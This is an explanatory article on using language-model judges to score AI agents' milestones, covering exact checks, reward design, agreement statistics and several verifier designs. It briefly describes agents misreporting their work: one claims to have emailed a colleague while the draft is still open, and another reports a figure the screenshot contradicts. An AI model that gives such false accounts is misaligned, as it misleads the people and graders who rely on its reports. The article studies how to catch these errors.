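# Language-model judges as checkers of whether an agent reached its milestones

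## What is a milestone, and why do exact checks reject valid routes?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps in a software environment. At each step it clicks, types, runs a command or calls a tool, then uses the result to choose its next action. Its trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including its actions, the screenshots or tool outputs it received, and its own messages. A milestone is an intermediate result that counts towards the task and can be checked separately. Papers also use the terms subgoal, checkpoint, key node and rubric item.

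People who build agents want to know which milestones an attempt reached so they can compare agents and train them. They usually check this with a small program that compares something in the attempt with a stored answer. This works only if the agent does the job in a way the program's author foresaw. Many projects now give the trajectory to a second language model, called the judge, with a written list of milestones, called the rubric, and ask it whether the agent reached each one.

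### A running example

Suppose an office worker gives a desktop agent this job. Copy the six March invoices from the Downloads folder into a new folder called March, and leave the originals where they are. Enter their sum in the budget spreadsheet, save the sheet as a PDF, and email it to a colleague, Dana, with a sentence on why March cost more than February. The rubric has five milestones:

1. Folder: the new folder March holds copies of all six invoices, and the originals are still in Downloads.
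2. Sum: the March row of the spreadsheet holds the correct total.
3. PDF: a PDF of the updated sheet exists.
4. Email: Dana has received a message with that PDF attached.
5. Explanation: the message gives the real reason for the higher cost, which is a yearly insurance bill among the invoices.

The person who wrote the task did it once by mouse and recorded every click: open the file manager, select the invoices, copy, choose "New Folder" from the menu, paste. That recording is the annotated route. A valid route is any sequence of actions that reaches the milestone and breaks no condition of the task. An agent that creates the folder and copies the files with two terminal commands has taken a valid route to the Folder milestone. Moving the invoices would be invalid because the worker asked for the originals to stay where they were.

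Real tasks run much longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from XLANG Lab, contains 108 desktop workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an expense claim, the agent must find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank site, and react to a message that arrives halfway through.

### Why one score at the end says little

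The simplest way to score the invoice task is a single check at the end that gives 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. An agent that never finds the Downloads folder and an agent that only forgets the attachment both get 0. *OSWorld 2.0* adds partial scores for this reason, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The two kinds of score differ widely in its results, where the strongest agent finished 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the partial credit.

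The idea goes back at least to *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a measure called progress rate. For tasks with subgoals, progress rate is the highest share of subgoals the agent has satisfied at any point so far. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, two small models of the time, completed 2.1% and 3.9% of the benchmark's tasks, both hard to distinguish from zero, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%.

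The problem is worse in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an update makes the behaviour in the higher-reward attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt with its group by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

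Four attempts at the invoice task might reach one, three, three and four of its five milestones. If only a finished task earns a reward, all four score 0. No attempt differs from the mean, so the update can't favour any of them. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) describes this failure for phone agents, and it also occurs when every attempt succeeds. If the reward is the share of milestones reached, the attempts score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO adjusts these scores to roughly −1.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1, so the update moves the model towards the attempt that got furthest.

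The practical benefit of milestone rewards is less settled than the arithmetic. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared a milestone-based reward with one that credited only correct format and top-tier results. A 30-billion-parameter model earned a medal on 27.3% of the tasks with the milestone reward and 13.6% with the other. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, at 22.7% against 18.2%. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome can suffice for long tasks if the rest of the training procedure is right, and points out that partial credit also goes to attempts whose overall approach is wrong. A milestone reward is also only as reliable as the check that decides whether the agent reached each milestone.

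### From the same click to a judge's reading

A programmatic check is code that inspects the environment or the output and returns a verdict without a language model. The strictest kind is an exact check, which passes only if an action, a string or a state equals a stored reference. Checks vary in how much freedom they leave the agent, as the Folder milestone shows.

The stricter checks compare the agent's actions with recorded ones. *HiconAgent* (2025), a method for training agents to operate graphical interfaces, gives 1 point if the type of the agent's action (such as a click, a scroll or typing) matches the recorded type, and 0 otherwise. A separate score covers the action's details; for a click, it decreases with distance from the recorded position. In the invoice task, the recorded action was a click on "New Folder", but the agent typed a command in the terminal. The action types differ,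 so the check fails even though the folder now exists.

A slightly looser check compares text or a location, such as the agent's final answer or the address of the page it ended on, with an expected value. For the Folder milestone, the author might test whether the file manager ever displayed the new folder's path. The agent in the terminal never opened the file manager, so it fails this check too.

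Most of AgentBoard's subgoals use this sort of matching. Ma and colleagues labelled the state that marks each subgoal as complete and recognised it with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The method needs every goal to have a single sequence of subgoals, so they edited the roughly 5% of problems that had more than one. An agent could still take detours between subgoals without losing credit. Across eight kinds of task, with 60 trajectories each, the measure correlated above 0.95 with people's ratings of progress. That is good evidence for pattern matching in small worlds where a task has one order of subgoals, but nobody can edit out the alternative routes through a desktop task.

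Similarity checks don't require identical wording. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector, to compare a description of the agent's current action with the text of the next milestone. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold, the milestone counts. Because this measures wording, "Run a copy command" might not score high enough against "paste the invoices into the new folder", while pasting them into the wrong folder would probably score very well. The method also requires milestones to be reached in order, because a pointer moves to the next one only after a match. An agent that entered the sum before copying the files would get no credit for the sum, and the pointer would then stay on that milestone because the agent has no reason to enter the sum again.

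Checking the final state ignores the route. A program lists the contents of the new folder and of Downloads, and the terminal route passes. *OSWorld 2.0* scores mostly in this way, and it compares the end state with all the checkpoints in no fixed order so that different solutions can pass. But the check can still reject a valid end state that its writer didn't anticipate. If the program expects a PDF called "budget.pdf" and the worker never specified a name, an agent that saves "budget-March.pdf" fails the check even though it has done the job.

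Many systems mix these methods. In ToolSandbox, a benchmark from Apple, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, start from the observation that "Multiple trajectories can lead to the same outcome." One of their tasks is to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off, and it has four milestones:

- the settings database shows the service as on;
- the agent has called the contact-search tool with the right arguments;
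- the agent has then called the message tool with the right arguments;
- the message database contains a text with exactly the right number and roughly the right content.

The milestones form a graph of what must precede what instead of a list, so the agent may turn on the service before or after it looks up the contact. Each milestone gets a similarity between 0 and 1 at each turn, and the score is the highest average similarity over all the ways of matching milestones to turns that respect the graph. "Minefields" are events that must not happen and that set the whole score to zero, which is one way to enforce a condition like leaving the originals in place. Two of the four milestones are still actions, so an agent that took the number from an earlier message and skipped the contact search would lose credit even if it sent the correct text.

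A judge's reading is at the flexible end. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from ToolSandbox and another benchmark and rewrote the subgoals as plain sentences such as "Agent should enable Wifi." A judge gets the trajectory and one sentence at a time and returns 1 or 0, and progress is the share of ones. For the Folder milestone, the sentence would be the one in the rubric above. It doesn't mention a menu, so two terminal commands with their output are as good evidence for it as a series of screenshots.

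### How much good work the strict checks reject

The best-known measurement covers whole tasks, not single milestones, but the same cause applies to both. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of web agents on five benchmarks and had six experts judge whether each one succeeded. They then compared the benchmarks' rule-based checks with the experts' judgments. When the rules marked an attempt as successful, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (the rules' precision). But the rules missed 44.1% of the attempts that the experts counted as successes (a recall of 55.9%).

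In one task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

The rules undercount some agents more than others, which can change their ranking. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, the experts credited GPT-4o with 42.3% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-VL with 33.3%. Under the rules, GPT-4o scored 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.5%, so the weaker agent ranked first.

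In a later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 of them from AgentRewardBench's collection. In 10.7% of the 150, the agent had in fact satisfied the task. This result is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because 10.7% is a share of failure verdicts, while the earlier figure is a share of successful attempts. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed and a check misses 13 of them, it has missed 43% of the successes. If it also correctly fails the other 70, it has issued 83 failure verdicts, of which about 16% are wrong.

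The audit is more useful for showing which checks make errors. On WebArena, answer matching caused 5 wrong rejections among 23 failures. OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, checks the machine's final state but still rejected valid alternative solutions in 8 of 57 cases. Dong and colleagues found no wrong rejections among 24 failures on WorkArena, where programs inspect specific database records. These samples are small, so the rate for any one benchmark could easily be off by a factor of two.

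Newer benchmarks still have this problem, including OSWorld 2.0, which set out to avoid relying on a single score at the end. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two bad cases from a review of the benchmark's checks by Scale AI, a company that builds training data and graders for agents. In one of them, task_010, the agent reads emails, picks out an approval letter from among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. This takes dozens of steps, but the grader makes only one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scores 0.0 on this task and two weaker models score 1.0.

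Task_018, in which the agent has to arrange a meeting by email and calendar, is closer to the invoice example. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that schedules the meeting by a slightly different path, or with a minor difference in formatting or a small offset in time, scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried. (The time offset could be a real mistake, depending on the task's instructions about the hour.) These two cases don't give an error rate for the benchmark, but they show that careful builders can miss such problems, since the OSWorld 2.0 team ran audits specifically to find correct solutions that its checks scored too low.

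### What an agent learns from an exact check

Wrongly rejecting a valid route makes an agent look worse than it is in evaluation, and in training it also teaches the agent to avoid that route. Suppose that six of eight attempts at the invoice task create the folder through the menu and two through the terminal, and that the reward comes from matching the recorded clicks, which use the menu. All eight attempts reach the Folder milestone, but only the six score. The update makes the agent more likely to use the menu and less likely to use the terminal. After enough rounds it hardly ever tries the terminal, even though the task never required the menu.

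Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, describe the underlying problem as partial verifiability, meaning that several actions may be correct on a given screen but the data can confirm only the demonstrated one. Training then treats the other correct actions as failures. Yang and colleagues argue that this biases the updates and weakens the link between step-by-step scores and success at real tasks. They keep the exact check but reduce its effect by holding the model near its starting point and giving less weight to the least reliable penalties.

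*MobiBench* (2025) measured this mismatch by testing one phone agent on the same set of tasks in several ways. Scoring each step against a single recorded path understated the agent's ability by 16.09 percentage points, about half of its true success rate. Accepting several valid actions at each step raised the score by 88.8% and closed most of the gap. Some of that increase probably overstates the agent's ability, because MobiBench returns the agent to the default path after every step, so the agent never faces the consequences of a longer detour.

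Rewarding milestones instead of actions helps only if the milestones describe results. Zheng and colleagues give the example "search button clicked", which requires a particular route just as a recorded click does. They noticed that once an agent discovers the search bar, it stops scrolling, and milestones written for scrolling no longer match what it does. So they let a language model rewrite the milestones whenever the agent finds a better path. The gain was modest. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, both models in the study scored 2.6 points higher than with fixed milestones written by people (31.0% against 28.4%, and 44.0% against 41.4%), but on a second set of tasks the larger model did slightly better with the fixed ones.

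*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a range of training setups that differ in how many points from a reference solution the model has to reach. If every small piece of the solution counts as a point, training comes close to plain imitation. With fewer points, further apart, the model can find its own, perhaps shorter, route between them.

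### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can accept the terminal route, but it can also give false credit, which is a verdict of "reached" on a milestone that the agent did not reach. For instance, the agent might write that it has emailed Dana while the draft is still open on the screen, and the judge might pass the Email milestone anyway. Leniency is a judge's tendency to give false credit. The opposite error, a verdict of "not reached" on a milestone that the agent reached, is a false rejection.

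In this example, people checked 100 milestones from a batch of attempts and found that the agents had reached 66 and missed 34. The table compares invented verdicts from an ordinary judge with those of a constant judge, which always returns "reached".

| Verdict | Agent reached it (66) | Agent did not reach it (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge: "reached" | 60 | 10 (false credit) |
| Ordinary judge: "not reached" | 6 (false rejection) | 24 |
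| Constant judge: "reached" | 66 | 34 (false credit) |
| Constant judge: "not reached" | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The ordinary judge scores 84% and the constant one 66%. Accuracy alone could make the constant judge look mediocre, when in fact it doesn't need the trajectory and scores 66% only because 66 of the 100 milestones were reached.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on reached milestones and the accuracy on unreached ones. The ordinary judge gets 60 of 66 reached milestones right (90.9%) and 24 of 34 unreached ones (70.6%), so its balanced accuracy is 80.7%. The constant judge gets 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

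Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The ordinary judge returned "reached" 70 times. Had it scattered those 70 verdicts at random, it would have agreed with people on 0.66 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 56.4% of the milestones. Its kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or about 0.63. For the constant judge, the agreement expected by chance is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0 = 66%, which is exactly what it achieved, and its kappa is 0.

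Neither measure shows which way a judge errs. The ordinary judge wrongly rejects 9% of reached milestones and wrongly credits 29% of unreached ones, so it is lenient. Anyone who wants to use it for training should know both rates.

The same gap between plain agreement and kappa can appear in real data. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two language models independently labelled the 150 failed attempts and agreed on 92.7% of them, but kappa was 0.71. Most of the attempts were genuine failures, so two raters who used each label as often as these models did would have agreed on about three quarters of the attempts by chance.

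## How does a judge decide whether a milestone was reached?

Using a judge takes five steps. Someone writes down the milestone and how to verify it, chooses the evidence the judge will see, asks the model whether the agent reached the milestone, gets back a verdict with reasons, and combines the verdicts on all the milestones into a score. Published systems differ most in what evidence the judge sees and how much it has to decide in one request.

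### Writing the milestone

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) tests web agents on 200 long tasks, such as planning a trip across several booking sites. Each rubric item has a requirement, which states a single thing to check, and a verification note, which describes how a grader should check it. For the Email milestone in the invoice task, the requirement could be that Dana has received a message with the PDF attached. The agent's screenshots can't show Dana's inbox, so the note has to specify what evidence is enough. It could call for a message in the Sent folder with Dana's address and the PDF's name, and add that an open draft doesn't count.

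Language models wrote most of these rubrics together with the tasks, and Jang and colleagues then checked all 1,225 items, an average of 6.1 per task. They also rewrote the tasks to make success visible, for example by asking the agent to leave certain pages open in tabs. Ordinary requests don't include such instructions, so they are probably harder to judge.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, Microsoft's judge for web agents. Their paper, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), reports that language models often add requirements to such rubrics that nobody stated. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. One attempt failed with 5 of 9 points under that rubric, but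 passed with 5 of 6 when the added requirements were removed.

Another problem is that when items overlap, the agent loses points several times for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues tell the judge to score each item in light of the information the agent had at that step. One agent had to find who among the members of two boy bands has the longest last name and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for the net worth item, because it did look up Timberlake's net worth. In the invoice task, an agent with a wrong total would fail the Sum milestone, but the error wouldn't affect the PDF milestone.

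Some rubric items apply only under a condition. If a user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the Universal Verifier counts the price item only if a direct flight exists. It also writes the rubric before any model has seen the trajectory. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the trajectory against it, and the model produced lenient items that fitted whatever the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their judge's improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

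### One call per milestone

The simplest design shows the judge the whole trajectory and asks about one milestone at a time. In *Odysseys*, each call contains the user's task (for context only), one rubric item with its verification note, a list of the agent's actions with one line per step, and every screenshot in order. The prompt casts the model as an expert evaluator of web agents and sets four rules:

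- Decide only on this item, and ignore anything else the task seems to require.
- Rely on what the screenshots and actions show, and don't invent anything beyond them.
- Count a filter, a sort order or a form only if the agent applied it and the effect is visible.
- Return a failure if a captcha or an access-denied page kept the agent from satisfying the item.

The judge writes its reasoning first, citing particular steps and screenshots, and ends with "success" or "failure". The citations show anyone who doubts a verdict where to look. If the judge passes the Email milestone and cites a screenshot of an open draft, a person can spot the mistake in seconds.

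*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) reused this judge for 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer and added a rule that a milestone fails if a later step undid it. For example, if the invoice agent copies the files into the March folder but later deletes the folder while tidying up, the Folder milestone fails. The *Odysseys* prompt doesn't settle this case, and the agent would keep the credit under AgentBoard's progress rate, which never falls.

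The MyPCBench judge receives at most the latest 200 screenshots. Attempts in the benchmark never reach that limit because they end after 100 turns, with one screenshot per turn. On much longer tasks, a limit like this would cut off the beginning of the attempt, so the judge could miss evidence that early milestones were reached.

This design sends every screenshot to the judge once for each milestone, so an attempt with 100 screenshots and six milestones requires it to process 600 images. Both benchmarks keep this affordable by using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose verdicts in *Odysseys* matched people's on 92.3% of items. A second drawback is that most images in each call are irrelevant to the milestone being judged, and the decisive evidence may appear in only one of them.

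### Choosing the evidence for each milestone

Earlier judges of whole web tasks dealt with long trajectories by leaving things out. The judge of the WebVoyager benchmark keeps only the last screenshots if there are too many, and another, WebJudge, keeps the ones that look most relevant to the task as a whole. The Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each item in the rubric (Rosset and colleagues call the items criteria). It works as follows:

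1. One call writes the rubric from the task alone, and another checks whether any criteria depend on each other.
2. A call scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
3. For each screenshot, a call rates how relevant it is to every criterion. These calls all run at the same time.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps the few screenshots with the highest ratings.
5. For each screenshot it kept, a call writes down what the image shows about the criteria in question.
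6. Further calls decide which conditional criteria apply and compare the rubric's assumptions with what the agent found. A product in the rubric may no longer exist, for instance.
7. A call scores the whole rubric again with the visual evidence, which overrides anything the agent claimed.
8. A call looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
9. A final call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

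The ratings from step 3 form a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. These rows come from a task to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon:

| Screenshot | Identify the face wash | Find it on Amazon | Go through the purchase up to the last step before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
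| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Agents mostly work through a task in order, so high ratings tend to run diagonally down the table. The program favours recent evidence in two ways. It breaks ties by choosing the later screenshot, and once a criterion has a screenshot rated above 7, it can ignore earlier ones rated below 5, such as screenshot 0 in the first column.

Scoring the rubric twice, first without screenshots and then with them, helps catch invented claims. In one attempt, the agent reported that a model had improved image captioning by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. The error was visible only in the screenshot, because the text alone made the figure look like it came from the page the agent had opened.

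Rosset and colleagues count 65 model calls for a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria: three for the rubric and the text-only score, 47 for the relevance ratings, ten for the evidence and five for the rest. To reduce random variation, they can repeat the last scoring steps and take the median score and the majority verdict. The method also depends heavily on the relevance ratings. If the only screenshot of Dana's address in the Sent folder gets a low rating for the Email criterion, no later step will examine it for that criterion.

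The Universal Verifier's scores on single criteria also mean something different from the verdicts in *Odysseys*. Suppose a login wall stops an agent before it can put a product in the cart. The *Odysseys* judge returns a failure. The Universal Verifier gives full points if the agent did its part and reported the obstacle, and records in its final verdict on the task that the user got nothing. This scoring is sensible for diagnosing agents, but it doesn't measure the share of milestones that the agent reached.

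### One call for everything

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, ended up with a single call. The benchmark, from NVIDIA, has 305 desktop tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each. A language model split each task into subgoals, following instructions that each subgoal should have one objective, need one application and be either complete or incomplete. People then corrected the lists and dropped tasks whose subgoals didn't build on one another in a fixed order.

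The judge has to label every step of the trajectory with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. In the first version, each call showed the judge one step and one subgoal and asked for a yes or no. With k steps and m subgoals, it took up to k × m calls to match steps to subgoals. For an average trajectory of 55 steps, that meant about 500 calls, plus follow-up questions wherever the answer was yes. All the calls could run at once, but the judge couldn't use the order of the subgoals, in which a step aimed at subgoal 3 comes after steps aimed at subgoal 2.

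The second version put all the subgoals in one call per step and listed the ones that earlier steps had been aimed at. This cut the number of calls to k. But each call depended on the previous call's answer, so the calls had to run one after another and judging took much longer.

Wang and colleagues then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier calls. The final version therefore uses one call, which contains the agent's reasoning, action and screenshot for every step, followed by the numbered subgoals. The judge returns a list with one entry per step and doesn't have to give reasons. The largest model they tried, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched people's final verdict on 94.1% of subgoals.

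A request with hundreds of screenshots can reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of this size, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size, the number of images or the length of the input. Running the judge over the full benchmark at the highest reasoning setting costs about $250 with the largest GPT-5.6 model and $15 with the smallest.

The table compares the number of calls for an attempt with 50 screenshots and six milestones, assuming the Universal Verifier keeps at most five screenshots per criterion.

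| Design | Calls | Content of a typical call |
|---|---|---|
| *Odysseys* and MyPCBench | 6 | one milestone, all screenshots |
| Universal Verifier | up to 88 | one screenshot, several milestones |
| *OSWorld-Pro*, first version | 300 or more | one step, one milestone |
| *OSWorld-Pro*, second version | about 50, in sequence | one step, all milestones |
| *OSWorld-Pro*, final version | 1 | all steps, all milestones |

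A subgoal counts as completed if the judge labels at least one step as completing it, so a single wrong label is enough to give false credit. Agents spent an average of about 19 steps on each subgoal that they advanced but never completed. If a judge wrongly labelled 1% of these steps as completing the subgoal, and its errors were independent, it would give false credit for about 17% of these subgoals. A judge that sees all the steps together is unlikely to make independent errors, so the real figure could be much lower.

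The final prompt also fixes the order of the subgoals by letting the judge label a step as aimed only at the subgoal that the previous step ended on or at the next one. This suits a benchmark that excludes tasks without a fixed order. In the invoice task, however, an agent could enter the sum before it copies the files, and the judge would then have no correct label for the later copying.

### A judge that opens files and runs tools

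Screenshots and action lists leave out a lot of information. A screenshot of the budget spreadsheet shows a number in the March row, but not whether it is the correct total. To check the Sum milestone, a judge has to open six invoices and add them up, which it can do if it has access to the computer.

Zhuge and colleagues proposed a judge called Agent-as-a-Judge in 2024 and tested it mainly on software development. The judge follows a planned sequence of steps, such as finding and reading the relevant files, before it reaches a verdict.

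In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more broadly, with 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, file systems and databases, and office programs. For everything except web search, they rebuilt the environment by replaying the agent's recorded actions up to the last one. The judge then started from the final state and could use its own tools to query the database or inspect the document, so it didn't have to rely on the trajectory. Replay works only if the same actions lead to the same state every time, so Shi and colleagues removed tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows.

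Judges with tools reached an F1 of 0.72 and beat judges without them by an average of 0.13. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.) However, most of the verdicts are on whole trajectories, and the benchmark focuses on tasks that need evidence from outside the trajectory, where tools are bound to help most.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared judges on individual rubric items. They drew 24 tasks at random from a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work. Tasks in the benchmark take a person five hours on average and produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 each attempted half of the 24 tasks. Two practising bankers then independently marked every rubric item as met or unmet, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of items,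 with a kappa of 0.82. The dataset, BankerVerifierBench, has 2,464 items, about 100 per task, of which 66.3% are met. The main measure is F1 on the unmet items, which gives no credit to a judge that marks every item as met.

Dücker and colleagues also built a judge called Gandalf on three principles. It chooses which files to open and which checks to run for each item, whereas Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed plan. It runs in the same environment as the agent, with the same programs and data. It also accepts general guidance about the field, such as accounting conventions needed to apply the rubric but not stated in it. Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished, works on a copy of the files, and can't change the original work. For each item, it returns a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it checked.

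They compared it with three other judges: AutoRubric, Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge. AutoRubric uses only the trajectory, including tool calls and their outputs, and makes one call per item, much like the judge in *Odysseys*. Archipelago converts the changed files into text and grades the text. The table gives each judge's percentage of wrong verdicts. Its last row comes from a second, unpublished set of 396 items about personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages.

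| Items | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banking items | 9.2 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| A figure matches the brief or the source | 4.8 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Accounting conventions | 10.9 | 13.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
| Visual presentation | 16.1 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Values that must agree across sheets or files | 15.4 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| All personal-assistant items | 5.3 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 7.6 |

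On the banking items, Gandalf's ability to open the files prevented only about one in six of the errors made by AutoRubric, which judges from the trajectory alone. AutoRubric did well on items that a single tool call settles, such as writing a figure into a cell, because the trajectory records the call. It did worse on accounting conventions, which depend on how the parts of the finished spreadsheet relate to each other. Access to the files hardly helped with visual presentation, and Gandalf did slightly worse than AutoRubric on values that must agree across files.

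Access to files also doesn't guarantee a good judge. Agent-as-a-Judge can open them and still made more errors than AutoRubric on both sets. Archipelago came close to Gandalf on the banking tasks but fell far behind on the personal-assistant tasks, where much depends on whether the agent sent a message or created an event. A text version of the changed files is poor evidence of those actions. The agent's own tool calls are much better evidence, which probably explains why AutoRubric came second on the personal-assistant tasks.

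These comparisons are between complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of any one principle. When Dücker and colleagues switched the guidance and the environment's special data tools on and off, F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881. They suspect the data tools were redundant because the agent had already saved much of the data to its folder and many rubric items state the expected value. Gandalf's makers also built both test sets, and only the banking set is public.

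Gandalf's clearest advantage is cost. With Gemini 3 Flash, it judged all 24 banking tasks for $9.81 with an F1 of 0.864, while Archipelago reached 0.852 for $46.73. Gandalf covers about half of a task's rubric in one session, so it opens each file once and uses it for many items. AutoRubric sends the full trajectory again for every item. With GPT-5.4, each AutoRubric request was about 357,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and a single task cost $189, so the researchers stopped the run. On the personal-assistant tasks, AutoRubric was cheaper, at $1.43 for the whole set compared with $7.68 for Gandalf, and their error rates differed by 2.3 percentage points.

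### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a task has $N$ milestones, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge returns "reached" for milestone $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $w_i$ be the weight of the milestone, with weights that add up to 1. There are three common ways to turn the verdicts into a score:

$$\text{share reached} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \qquad \text{weighted sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i v_i \qquad \text{all required} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

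If the invoice agent reaches every milestone except Explanation, the share reached is 4/5, or 0.8. If Explanation carries a weight of 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.7. The all-required score is 0.

*Odysseys* and MyPCBench both report the all-required score. *Odysseys* also reports the share of milestones reached, and MyPCBench also reports the weighted sum. As in *OSWorld 2.0*, partial-credit scores are much higher than full-success rates. In MyPCBench, Claude Opus 4.6 earned a weighted sum of 81.8% and satisfied every item on 55.4% of tasks. For Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open model, the figures were 42.5% and 7.6%.

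The Universal Verifier uses a variant with points, so that an agent can earn part of a criterion. It divides the points earned by the points available, counting only the set $\mathcal{A}$ of criteria that apply:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

The judge's mistakes also affect the rules differently. Suppose a task has six milestones, and the judge recognises 95% of reached milestones and wrongly credits 10% of unreached ones, with independent errors. An attempt that reached all six gets an all-required score of 1 only if the judge gets every verdict right. The probability of that is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the judge rejects roughly a quarter of true successes even though it is rarely wrong about any one milestone. An attempt that missed exactly one milestone passes only if the judge recognises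 the five reached milestones and also credits the missing one, which has a probability of 0.95⁵ × 0.10, or about 8%.

The share of milestones reached changes much less. An attempt that reached every milestone averages 0.95 instead of 1, and one that missed a single milestone averages 0.81 instead of 0.83. But individual scores vary more than these averages suggest. A perfect attempt may score 1, 0.83 or 0.67, depending on how many milestones the judge wrongly marks as missed.

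Requiring an agent to pass every rubric item is harsher when the rubric is longer. Rubrics in *Odysseys* have three to twelve items. With the same judge, an agent that truly succeeded would pass 86% of the time with three items and 54% of the time with twelve. With the hundred or so items in a banking task, it would pass less than 1% of the time, so only a partial score makes sense for that task.

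When failures are common, they can make up a sizable share of the attempts that pass, even if each failure is unlikely to pass. Suppose 100 attempts include 20 true successes and 80 that missed exactly one of the six milestones. The all-required rule passes about 15 of the successes and 6 of the failures, so nearly 30% of the attempts that pass are failures.

The weakest assumption in these figures is that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads one screenshot that bears on three milestones, it may get all three wrong. Without the assumption, the pass rate for true successes can be anywhere from 70%, if no attempt has more than one error, to 95%, if the errors always occur together. For attempts that missed one milestone, the pass rate can't exceed 10%, because the judge credits the missing milestone only 10% of the time.

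## How often do judges agree with people about single milestones?

Researchers measure how often a judge errs by having people label the milestones of some attempts and counting how often the judge agrees. People disagree with each other too, so the better studies also have two people label the same milestones separately. If two people match on 91% of milestones, a judge that matches them on 90% has almost no room to improve.

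### Did the agent complete the subgoal?

*OSWorld-Pro* has the largest set of human labels, covering 2,814 subgoals from 305 attempts, one per task. An annotator went through each attempt step by step, which took between 5 and 20 hours. A reviewer labelled the same attempt without seeing the annotator's labels, then compared the two versions and sent the work back if they differed on more than 5% of the steps.

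The reviewers' blind labels are the human baseline, and they match the annotators' labels on the final status of 95.6% of subgoals. The best judge's 94.1% is therefore close to what a second person achieves. Wang and colleagues also compared the share of subgoals completed in each task. The judge's figure is off by an average of 7 percentage points and the reviewers' by 4. (If the annotators had already corrected their labels by the time of this comparison, the baseline is a little too high and the judge is even closer to a second person.)

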